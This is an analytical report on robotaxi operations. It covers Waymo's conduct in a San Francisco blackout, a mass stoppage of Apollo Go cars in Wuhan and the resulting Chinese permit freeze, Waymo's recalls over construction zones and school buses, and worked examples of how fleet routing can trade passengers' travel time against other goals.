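By the end of January, Waymo could mark a region as blacked out. This gives cars there the reason the signals are dark, so they send fewer confirmation requests (last row of the table). Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that staff can step in earlier.

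Marking the region is probably the more important change, but it removes a human check. The loss may be small, since the wrong answer in Austin showed that such a check can make a car less safe. Waymo says its software confidently recognises dead signals in most situations, and the checks were presumably meant for the few in which it doesn't.

At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also given its hotline staff more training and created a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It wouldn't say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

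Two Waymo managers explained why the company hadn't acted sooner. Chinmay Jain said PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic. Sam Cooper said Waymo didn't immediately cancel trips under way and pause the service because its procedure is to get riders safely to their destinations. Leaving passengers on a dark street in the rain would have been unkind, but Waymo could have stopped accepting new bookings while it finished the existing trips. By 5 p.m. it had known about dark signals for five hours.

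The changes are specific to traffic lights, and the next emergency may be different. SFMTA said San Francisco has to prepare for a major earthquake, with gas leaks, fires and damaged roads. It asked the state to require every robotaxi company to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, and to test the plan with the city. Smith said that if the power cut had also brought down all wireless communications, no car could have received help.

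### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8.57 on a Tuesday evening, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). TechNode (2026) reported that the cars had stopped on main roads and elevated expressways, some in the fast lane with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, according to the Reuters report *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

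*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account by Lu Guanggu, a passenger who was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His trip normally takes about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours that night. The app continued to show the trip as active, and customer service didn't answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors would open, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Apollo Go later offered him the ride free, another free trip and two 20-yuan vouchers.

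Other passengers had different experiences with the emergency button. One saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button and reached an agent within seconds, who said there was a network fault and let him get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another said that the call disconnected each time he pressed the button, and that he had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the technology section of a Chinese news site.

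Police said passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt, GDN Online reported. But Wang mentions videos of other vehicles running into the back of some stopped cars. A passenger on an elevated road therefore had to choose between getting out into moving traffic and staying in a car that might be hit, so Lu could open his door but couldn't safely get out.

Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure", which implies little more than that the cars had the same problem. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it was investigating the cause and would publish its conclusions. By 23 July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed any details, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily found in September that Apollo Go still hadn't explained the cause or what it had fixed.

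Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian News, which published Wang's article, that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. This fits the message Lu heard and what the agent told the other passenger. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, states as fact that the cars lost their connection to the cloud, which triggered a minimal-risk strategy that made them stop where they were. It gives no source, so it adds little to Zhu's opinion.

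If the cars did lose contact, they may still have been able to drive. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over. Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system had responded, which suggests that it could move but needed an instruction to do so. Waymo says its cars look for a place to pull over when they lose contact, whereas the cars in Wuhan seem to have needed the connection even to pull over.

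### China's pause on permits

Apollo Go stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan on 1 April. A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new permits, as Gioino (2026) reported. The industry ministry and two other bodies met officials from cities with robotaxis and demanded a full safety review, according to Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE. During the suspension, companies couldn't add driverless cars to their fleets, begin new tests or expand to new cities.

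The suspension also applied to Apollo Go's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). If regulators suspected that Apollo Go's cars had stopped because they depended on a connection, they had good reason to check other fleets for the same weakness before letting them grow, even if the suspension seems hard on companies whose cars had kept going.

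The review ended in late June, and the authorities gradually resumed issuing permits in July. One of the first allowed Momenta, another Chinese company, to run trials in Shenzhen. A mandatory national standard was also close to approval. According to 凤凰网科技's commentary, the draft completed on 16 June requires a driving system to handle the situation by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A car that stops in a fast lane and waits for instructions would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

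The service in Wuhan has only partly returned. Residents saw Apollo Go cars on the roads from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August people could book them in three districts, mostly away from the busy centre. FintecDaily reported that users in the city's economic development zone completed trips, while those in Caidian district waited a long time without getting a car.

The latest account leaves it unclear whether commercial service had resumed. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), published on a Chinese business site on 27 November, says that some areas had gradually resumed service. But it also quotes local officials as telling a resident that Apollo Go was doing road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot. The August bookings may have been a limited trial, or the service may have shrunk again. According to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), Baidu's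 third-quarter results don't mention Wuhan, which had been Apollo Go's largest driverless service area in China, though they describe progress in Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong and claim an excellent safety record.

### One fault, many cars

A power cut had already disrupted San Francisco when Waymo's cars made the congestion worse. The cars got stuck one at a time, as each reached a situation it couldn't handle, and nearly all eventually drove away. In Wuhan, there was no reported emergency until the robotaxis stopped. They stopped at about the same time, and some passengers waited up to two hours for help.

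Even so, the cars in both cities stopped when they couldn't confirm that it was safe to continue, which would have been sensible for a single car. Other drivers can usually get round one stationary car, and a company can send someone to fetch it, but a hundred stopped cars also delay the people coming to move them.

The average number of breakdowns is a poor guide to this danger. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of stopping in a given hour, independently of the others. About eight will stop, and hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose all 800 depend on one system, which has a 1% chance of failing in that hour and stopping every car. The average is still eight, so an operator could report the same average reliability per car in both cases. But in the second case, no car stops in 99 hours out of 100, and in the other hour all 800 do. A shared fault this common would probably appear within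 days. One with a 0.01% chance of occurring each hour would take more than a year on average to appear, and until then the fleet might look perfectly reliable.

Human drivers would also have been late that Saturday. San Francisco had long queues that Waymo didn't cause, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions. But each driver decided separately what to do. One could edge across, another could turn back, and a third could park and walk home. Their decisions aren't completely independent, since thousands may follow the same navigation app onto the same road, but a lost connection wouldn't make them all stop. However, a driver who takes a chance at a dark junction may hit someone, which a Waymo waiting for an answer is unlikely to do.

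Smith would address part of the problem by tightening the definition of a minimal risk condition. J3016 accepts a stop in a traffic lane, and he has argued for several years that it should set a minimum standard. If a car waiting for help pauses in a busy lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks its system is better described as Level 3 than Level 4. (A Level 3 system drives but relies on a person to take over when it asks.) A stricter definition might well have helped in Wuhan, where the cars needed to get out of the fast lane. It would help less in a blackout, because 800 cars can't all count on finding free kerb space.

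An operator can also limit how many cars it sends into an area where they may all need help. In the worked example the limit would be 350, so Waymo would have had to withdraw the other 450 before the queue formed, while most were still driving normally and passengers still wanted them. It was already sending some cars back to the depot at three o'clock that afternoon, because the power had failed there too.

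## Waymo's software recalls: faults that came back after the fix

During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars stood still in other people's way. In April 2026, some of its cars began driving into freeway construction zones that were closed to traffic. Waymo made changes across its fleet in April and again in June to stop this, but more cars entered closed lanes after each change.

The June correction was a software recall, a formal remedy for a safety defect, delivered to every affected vehicle as an update. In a traditional recall, owners have to take their cars to a dealer, and some never do. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so it can update them without asking anybody.

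### From closed ramps to closed lanes

Waymo extended its robotaxi service to freeways in November 2025, starting with Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo reported in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that on 11 April a car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April.

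The next day Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the fleet's awareness of closures and its response to them. That was a reasonable first step, because the Phoenix closures were planned and better information could have kept the cars away.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes in a different way. They were already on the freeway and drove between cones into an adjacent lane that crews had closed. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both. For example, a car hemmed in by merging traffic might move into an empty lane as the safest option, even if the lane is empty because people are working in it.

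### Elliot Slade's ride

One of the seven cars was carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée from San Mateo to their home in San Francisco's Mission District. Slade often used Waymos in the city, but this one took the freeway. About five minutes along Highway 101, the lanes began to merge and, he said, the car "started freaking out" (CBS News, *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo as it sped through construction*).

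In a post on X soon afterwards, reproduced by the motoring site Guessing Headlights, Slade wrote that "a remote operator or something" had come on and told the couple to keep their seatbelts on. The car tried to merge and couldn't. Slade assumed it would pull over, but it drove through the cones and accelerated along the closed lane.

The couple saw construction signs, flashing lights, police, and shapes they took for trucks. Slade told a local television reporter, Johns (2026), in *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, that a highway patrol car came after them and he heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". He said he told his fiancée they were going to die.

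Slade estimated that the car was going 70 miles an hour, and it kept accelerating for roughly 20 seconds. At 70 it would have covered about 0.4 miles in those 20 seconds. He couldn't climb into the driver's seat or open a door, and he said no one was picking up. An agent who answered within Waymo's usual 60 seconds could easily have come on after the acceleration ended. The "Pull over" button relied on the same software.

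The police didn't manage to stop the car either. It left the construction zone, took an exit and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood. A Waymo representative spoke to the couple only after the car had pulled over. She said it had looked like a stressful experience and asked whether they wanted to continue the journey. They got out and took an Uber home. Waymo later offered them three free rides, worth up to $40 each.

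It is unclear whether anyone at Waymo helped the car off the freeway, or who spoke to the couple before the car went through the cones. The voice may have been a recording. If it was a person, someone at the company knew the car was in trouble before the most dangerous part of the ride and couldn't prevent what followed.

### The June recall

Waymo's committee met again on 19 May and restricted freeway driving a second time. Two days later the company announced a halt to all freeway trips, according to Moneywise's *We’re going to die right here in the Waymo*. Waymo told CNBC that the halt was voluntary and that it had notified state and federal regulators, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

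A second internal body, the Safety Board, took up the matter on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall a week later. The filing that NHTSA received on 17 June covered 3,871 cars but only outlined the remedy. In an amended version two weeks later, Waymo said it had begun updating cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June, before all the cars had the new software.

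The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave the zones more weight against other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. This last change would have been the most useful to Slade, because it can limit the danger after the software has made a mistake. Waymo also let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone, and made further changes to keep cars out of planned closures.

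Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineering professor who studies driverless car safety, criticized Waymo in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He pointed out that this was the third time the company had kept operating after a quick fix and then had more incidents. The other two cases involved school buses and flooded roads. In the flood case, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, and every affected car had these interim changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. In May the company still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

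Koopman thinks such restrictions fail because a company can't track every hazard as it appears. The April measures fit his explanation. A list of closures can keep a car off a closed ramp, but it doesn't help much once the car is next to a row of cones it misreads. Scott Moura, of the University of California, Berkeley, told Johns that road agencies now feed details of their construction work into data exchanges that connect to vehicles. This should reduce the number of work zones that cars encounter unexpectedly, though crews will sometimes put out cones before anyone has updated the data.

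Koopman also wrote that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on 11 April, after the first event. This criticism is weaker, because he acknowledges that Waymo hasn't said whether it did.

### Burlingame and Interstate 280

Waymo's June remedy involved a formal recall and five weeks with its cars off freeways. Yet its cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure near Burlingame on US 101, the freeway Slade had taken.

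Waymo recorded 13 events in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November. The update may still have helped. By autumn Waymo had a larger fleet and had added freeway service in Austin, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen. The summer may also have been quiet, unless the later count starts on 1 October only because the company's review began then. Judging the fix would require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly, which Waymo hasn't published.

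On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic behind their patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a maneuver called a "traffic break", so that others could clear debris. A Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers blocked it with their vehicles, and that it then stayed behind them with the other traffic. A video filmed from another car drew more than 3.3 million views.

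The officers overrode the car within moments, but only by blocking it with their own vehicles. The June update had improved how Waymo's cars responded to emergency vehicles when the software detected a possible construction zone. Clearing debris from an open freeway doesn't create a construction zone, so this part of the fix may never have applied.

### California's test for an imminent hazard

The California DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, barring its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The restriction covers both the deployment permit, under which Waymo carries the public, and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The public learned of it on 17 November.

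The California DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard". Its 2026 rules define this as an operating condition with "a substantial likelihood that a severe injury" may occur, or that an existing severe injury may get worse, if the company keeps operating until an investigation is complete. The definition doesn't require that anyone has been hurt, or that the department has found the cause.

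Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. That is relevant to how likely an injury is, but it doesn't rule one out, because people work on foot in these zones. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that a department spokesman gave their presence as a reason for the ban and said similar incidents had occurred on 18 May.

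The company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That is harder to accept, because three cars entered the same closure on 5 November and seven entered closed lanes on 18 May. Cars that share software tend to share its mistakes, so when one car makes an error, the next to arrive may repeat it.

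The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and it has set no date for a decision. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, so it has a way to gather that evidence.

Waymo also suspended freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Its cars still use ordinary streets, where the company says it provides over half a million trips a week. Passengers lose time, as Alma did on her hour-long commute, but the suspension can take effect before anyone works out why the software fails.

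On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet, including cars with the newer sixth-generation system. One recall covers closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions but didn't stay stopped when something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

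Waymo finished the update for hand signals on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed that recall. It still had no software fix for the freeway fault on 30 November, when Rivers reported that the cars were staying off freeways while the company worked on one.

### The school-bus fix

The school-bus fault had followed a similar course a year earlier, but it began with a software update. Waymo's software is designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and drove the car past the flashing lights to clear the road. Waymo explained this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

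In both the school-bus and freeway cases, a sensible precaution could outweigh a more important one. A human driver can make the same misjudgement, but a software update can introduce it into thousands of cars within weeks.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed a bus with its stop arm still out. Engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee approved a correction outside the normal release schedule, and it reached all the affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault, the last dated 14 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, for 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

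The incidents continued. According to GovTech, Austin's school district complained that the updates "are clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". It described a Waymo driving past a stopped bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading, The Robot Report wrote. That would have protected pupils whether or not the software worked, much as staying off freeways protects road crews.

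On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a completed recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency did so because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the remedy.

Some of those later incidents may have had other causes. In the January case in Austin, the car stopped correctly but drove on after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Correcting the prediction software wouldn't prevent that kind of error. NHTSA is therefore examining both what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate.

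Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, the improvement is probably real, though it came some months after the fix that was supposed to deal with the problem. Citations also miss some incidents, because somebody has to see the car and report it. The first known event of September 2025 didn't lead to a citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

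### One update for every car

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo changed how 3,067 cars behaved around school buses. No programme for human drivers could match that. If as many people in several states were passing school buses illegally, the authorities would have to catch them one at a time, and a fine or a course might not change their habits. Waymo's change did not depend on drivers remembering a lesson or choosing to follow it.

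But the change was incomplete, so every car still carried whatever part of the fault remained. Tests before a release won't necessarily find it. Suppose the corrected software still mishandles one freeway closure in 1,000. If testers try it on 100 closures, the chance that they see no failure at all is:

0.999^100 = 0.90, or 90%

The update would very probably pass. If the fleet then met 200 closures a night, a car would go wrong about once every five nights. These invented numbers show how a company can test a fix honestly, find no fault, and see the fault again within a week. Koopman told Moneywise that miles driven with older software shouldn't count as evidence for a new version. For a rare fault, this means the company has to gather the evidence again after every significant update, partly with passengers on board.

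The table shows how long each correction took. The numbers in brackets are days since the first known incident, or since 1 October for the autumn freeway case.

| Fault | First known incident | Action to keep cars away | Fix in every car | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None described in the recall filing | 17 November 2025 (56) | 10 December 2025 (79) |
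| Freeway closures, spring | 11 April 2026 | Restriction after the review began on 20 April (9 or more); second restriction on 19 May (38) | 29 June 2026 (79) | 17 June 2026 (67) |
| Freeway closures, autumn | 1 October 2026 or later | State ban on 11 November (41) | None by 30 November | 19 November 2026 (49) |

A driver who strays into a coned-off lane can usually brake within seconds of noticing the cones. Slade's car took about 20 seconds just to stop accelerating, and the update that might have slowed it reached the last car six weeks later. An update is bound to take longer than braking, though, because it has to be written and checked to work in every car, while braking helps only one.

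A passenger needs someone to correct the car on the spot, but during Slade's ride, neither he, Waymo's staff nor the police could do so in time. While the updates were still unreliable, Waymo's quickest way to protect the next passenger was to stop the software from choosing freeway routes. It did so on 19 May, a day after the seven incidents. In November, California imposed its ban six days after the closure at Burlingame, and by then three more cars had entered closed lanes.

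## Fleet routing: whose travel time the operator minimises

When Waymo took its cars off freeways, it changed the route of every trip that would have used one. Operators make smaller decisions like this all day, because the same software directs all their cars. A navigation app recalculates a quick route for each driver separately, whereas a fleet's software can search for the combination of routes that does best on the operator's chosen measure, even if some passengers would have arrived sooner by another road.

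### Matching cars to passengers

The software must assign a car to each passenger before it chooses any roads. Sending everyone the nearest car can make the total wait longer. Suppose Ann is 2 minutes from the first car and 4 from the second, while Ben is 3 minutes from the first and 9 from the second. If Ann gets the first car, they wait 11 minutes in total. If Ben gets it, they wait 7 minutes in total, but Ann waits 4 minutes instead of 2 without being asked.

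*Robo-Taxi Fleet Coordination with Accelerated High-Capacity Ridepooling* (Li, Gammelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that makes such choices for thousands of people who may share cars. The controller collects ride requests in one-minute batches. Each request has limits on how long the passenger may wait and how late she may arrive. The controller works out which requests could share a car, lists the trips each car could make within every passenger's limits, and then picks trips for the whole fleet at once.

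The number of possible combinations grows so fast that checking them all takes too long. The researchers tried two shortcuts: a model trained to predict which combinations would fail, and a way of splitting the problem into parts that a computer can solve in parallel. They tested both in simulation on about 26,000 real trips from a morning rush in Manhattan, giving the controller 30 seconds to find an answer. Both reduced the time cars spent driving empty, which they treat as a key measure of performance.

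The limits on waiting and delay are the passenger's only protection in this arrangement. Within those limits, the controller can delay one person to make the fleet run better. Whoever sets the maximum delay, whether at three minutes or ten, therefore decides how much time a passenger can lose for the fleet's benefit.

### Where the empty cars go

The controller also sends empty cars to the next passenger or to a place where it predicts bookings. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, a newsletter article based on state data for the third quarter.

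An empty car has no passenger to object to its route, but people who live along it may. In spring 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, filmed groups of empty Waymos driving in, turning round and leaving. Parents worried about children waiting for the school bus. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026), they wrote to Waymo and got no response, so they went to their council member and the state transport department.

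Waymo told reporters that it had already dealt with the problem. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*, the company said that it positions cars near busy areas to respond quickly to demand and that it had worked with its "fleet partner" on the routing, but it didn't explain what had sent the cars to that street. Passengers in Atlanta book Waymos through Uber's app, so it isn't clear whose software sent the cars there.

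Residents of Westchester, Los Angeles, complained that Waymos were parking on their blocks at all hours, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). A car waiting nearby shortens the next passenger's wait, which benefits both the passenger and Waymo, but the neighbours' inconvenience counts only if someone at the company includes it in the calculation.

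### Two roads and 100 cars

Choosing the paths is harder, because cars on the same road slow one another down. A made-up example shows why a central controller can do better than drivers who choose their own routes.

Every morning 100 cars travel from a suburb to the town centre. Road A is short but gets congested, so the trip takes 10 + 0.25x minutes when x cars use it. Road B is longer but has plenty of room, so the trip always takes 30 minutes.

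If drivers choose for themselves, they move to road A as long as it is quicker. They stop when 80 cars are on it, because the trip then takes 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 30 minutes, the same as the alternative. At that point, road A saves nobody any time.

A controller that wanted the lowest total for all 100 cars would minimise

total = x(10 + 0.25x) + 30(100 − x)

which is lowest when x is 40. Those 40 cars take 20 minutes and the 60 on road B take 30, so the average is 26. Compared with free choice, 40 people save ten minutes each and nobody loses any.

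Drivers free to choose their own route wouldn't keep to this plan. A driver who switched from B to A would be the 41st car there and take 20.25 minutes, saving herself 9.75 minutes. She would also add a quarter of a minute to each of the other 40 trips, or 10 minutes in total, so the other drivers together would lose slightly more than she gained. More drivers would follow, each delaying the others more than the last did, until road A had 80 cars again.

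A robotaxi passenger on road B can't switch, so the operator can hold the average at 26 minutes. It can also rotate passengers between the roads so that the same 60 people don't travel slowly every day. Each passenger then gets road A on two days out of five, and everyone averages 26 minutes.

On real roads, delay often rises more steeply with traffic than in this example. Brown and Das use a standard formula in which delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, so driving a road at its rated capacity takes 15% longer than driving it empty, and at twice its capacity it takes 3.4 times as long as when empty. Keeping the last few cars off a crowded road can therefore save a lot of time.

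A toll could also get the better result while leaving drivers a choice. A toll on road A worth 10 minutes of a driver's time would make its 20 minutes feel like 30. With 40 cars there, nobody would want to switch, and a driver in a hurry could still pay to use it. London and Stockholm have charged drivers to enter their centres for years, so Brown and Das go too far when they write that democratic societies have repeatedly rejected such charges because drivers thought them unfair or unnecessary. But charges that vary with the traffic on each road are much rarer, so it makes sense that researchers hope to get the same benefit from routing software.

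### When people drive half the cars

If people drive 50 of the 100 cars and a fleet operates the other 50, the result depends on whose travel time the operator minimises.

If the operator minimises its own riders' total travel time, it puts 15 of its cars on road A and the other 35 on road B. All 50 human drivers also use road A because it is quicker, so 65 cars share it and each takes 26.25 minutes. The cars on road B take 30 minutes. The fleet's riders therefore average 28.9 minutes, compared with 26.25 for the human drivers.

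| What the fleet minimises | Cars on road A | Average for its riders | Average for human drivers | Average for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rider's own trip | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The total for its riders | 65 | 28.9 | 26.25 | 27.6 |
| The total for everybody | 50 | 30 | 22.5 | 26.25 |

In the second row, the fleet saves about 244 minutes compared with the first by keeping some of its cars off road A, and 188 of those minutes go to people who aren't its customers. The last row is worse for the operator, because doing the most for the town means keeping all its cars off road A. Its riders' trips then take 30 minutes, the same as with no coordination, while everyone else gets home seven and a half minutes sooner.

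A company would have trouble selling rides routed to minimise total congestion. Its passengers can't refuse the route, but they can drive themselves instead, and on these figures they would save time by doing so. An operator competing for customers therefore has a reason not to route this way unless a city pays or requires it to.

If one fleet carries all 100 people, the total travel time for its riders is the total for everybody, and the conflict goes away. But a passenger who still has a car could leave the fleet and take road A in about 20 minutes. The 26-minute average lasts only if few people can do this, or if they prefer riding to driving enough to accept the extra time.

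### Routing to win customers

An operator may care less about anyone's travel time than about how many people use its service. In *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025) work out which routes such an operator would choose for its connected and automated vehicles (CAVs). The analysis is mathematical and uses no data from a real fleet.

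In the model, every car can drive itself, and each morning its owner either drives or hands it to the fleet operator, which then picks the road. The paper assumes that people compare the two options by time, but that a minute of being driven doesn't feel the same as a minute at the wheel. It might feel like 42 seconds (a factor of 0.7) to somebody who likes being driven, or 78 seconds (a factor of 1.3) to somebody who dislikes it.

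If people mind a minute of riding as much as a minute of driving, an operator with a fixed plan can keep every customer only by copying the routes they would have chosen themselves. On the two roads above, that puts 80 cars on road A, and coordination brings no benefit. To keep every customer while achieving the 26-minute average, the operator needs passengers for whom a minute of riding feels like no more than about 46 seconds of driving.

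The operator could also treat passengers differently. In one of the paper's examples, it always gives the quick road to passengers who are indifferent to automated driving and the slow road to those who enjoy it. Everybody stays, and the total travel time is as low as possible. But the operator has to estimate each passenger's tolerance, which Jamróz and colleagues suggest inferring from how people behave as conditions change. A patient passenger would then get the slow road every day because she had never complained.

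None of this attracts people with a factor above 1, who would rather drive even if the fleet offered them the fastest road. The paper also describes a strategy that does attract them. The original uses abstract units of time, and here one unit is 20 minutes.

Each of two identical roads takes 20 minutes when empty and 40 if every car uses it. With the cars split evenly, both take 30. Nine people in ten have a factor of 0.7 and the rest have 1.3. Every morning the operator in effect tosses a coin, then sends 90% of the cars down one road and 10% down the other, so the busy road takes 38 minutes and the quiet one 22.

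The fleet always sends the people who like being driven down the busy road, where their 38-minute trip feels like 26.6 minutes. It always sends the tenth who are reluctant to be driven down the quiet road, where 22 minutes feel like 28.6. Anyone driving themselves would have to guess which road was clear and would average 30 minutes. Everyone therefore prefers the fleet, even though its average trip takes 36.4 minutes, over six minutes longer than with an even split.

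Jamróz and colleagues sketch how an operator might reach that point. It first copies the routes people already take, and the 90% join because they like being driven. It then starts choosing the fleet's routes by coin toss, so the remaining drivers' trips take 21 minutes on some days and 39 on others. Finally, the operator offers those drivers a reliable 22-minute trip.

The uncertainty would be worse for those drivers than the averages suggest. If a driver's trip is equally likely to take 22 or 38 minutes, and being a minute late is twice as bad as being a minute early, then by the paper's calculation she should allow 38 minutes every day. She would arrive 16 minutes early on half her trips.

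The weak point is the assumption that drivers can't find out which road is busy before they leave. With live traffic on her phone, a driver could pick the quiet road every morning and take 22 minutes, less than even the best-off fleet passengers, so customers would leave and the strategy would collapse. An app can't report a jam before it forms, so the earliest drivers would still have to guess, but it would help most of the others.

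The model also has a single starting point, a single destination and roads that never meet, and it lets people join or leave the fleet instantly. Its factors of 0.7 and 1.3 are illustrative. Jamróz and colleagues call their results "strong evidence" that collective routing in an unregulated market may harm society, but it would be fairer to say they have proved that such a strategy can work in a very simple road network.

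It would also need far more cars than any operator has. Hubbard puts Waymo's record month in California at about 51,000 rides a day, spread over several cities in a state of nearly 40 million people. A fleet with a few per cent of the traffic can't jam one road to make another attractive.

### Detours that collect traffic data

A small fleet can still lengthen its passengers' trips to collect traffic data. Robotaxis record the traffic around them with cameras and other sensors, and a city or a mapping company might pay for the data. Wang and Feng (2026), in *RoboSense*, simulate a fleet routed partly to collect this data.

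The town is a grid of 25 junctions, 400 metres apart, with traffic lights at each. The software divides the roads into short stretches, mostly 80 metres long, and counts a stretch as observed while a robotaxi is on it. Two robotaxis on the same stretch observe no more than one would, so the fleet can observe more of the network by spreading out. Every 100 seconds, the controller chooses new routes for the whole fleet, weighing average travel time against the share of the network the fleet can observe. All robotaxis follow their assigned routes exactly.

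Without a limit, a controller that gave data a high weight might keep a car driving around indefinitely. Wang and Feng therefore let it add at most two blocks, or 800 metres, to a car's remaining distance. They allow no detour while the car still has more than 2,400 metres to go, or once it has travelled more than 4,800 metres.

The table compares the lightest weight on data with the heaviest.

| Robotaxis' share of traffic | Average trip, lightest weight | Average trip, heaviest weight | Network observed |
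|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, detours allowed | 768 seconds | 1,104 seconds | 3.3%, rising to 4.6% |
| 5%, detours allowed | 776 seconds | 1,065 seconds | 8.0%, rising to 10.8% |
| 10%, detours allowed | 797 seconds | 1,023 seconds | 14.2%, rising to 19.1% |
| 10%, no detours | 764 seconds | 743 seconds | 13.7%, rising to 15.2% |

At a 10% share, the heaviest weight makes the average trip almost four minutes and about 1,000 metres longer. The added distance exceeds the 800-metre allowance, presumably because the allowance restarts each time the controller replans. A passenger would care about a cap on the whole trip rather than on each decision.

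The last row is more encouraging. When the controller could choose only among the shortest-distance routes, spreading the cars out improved its traffic predictions and made trips quicker. Trips averaged 724 seconds at the best setting, 40 fewer than at the lightest weight. Some of the paper's averages vary by nearly that much from one setting to the next, but here all eight of the heavier weights gave faster trips than the two lightest, so the gain is probably real within the simulation.

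Wang and Feng also tried giving more credit for stretches with more vehicles on them, which led the controller to send robotaxis into congestion. With a 2% share, the average trip rose from 768 seconds to as much as 1,224. This routing is useful to an agency studying traffic jams, but it puts passengers in those jams by design.

It is unclear whether the simulated cars carry passengers, because they travel from a start to a destination but the simulation leaves out pickups and drop-offs. Wang and Feng point out that robotaxis spend a good deal of time without passengers and could gather data then without making anyone late. They also suggest offering incentives to passengers who accept a slightly longer trip.

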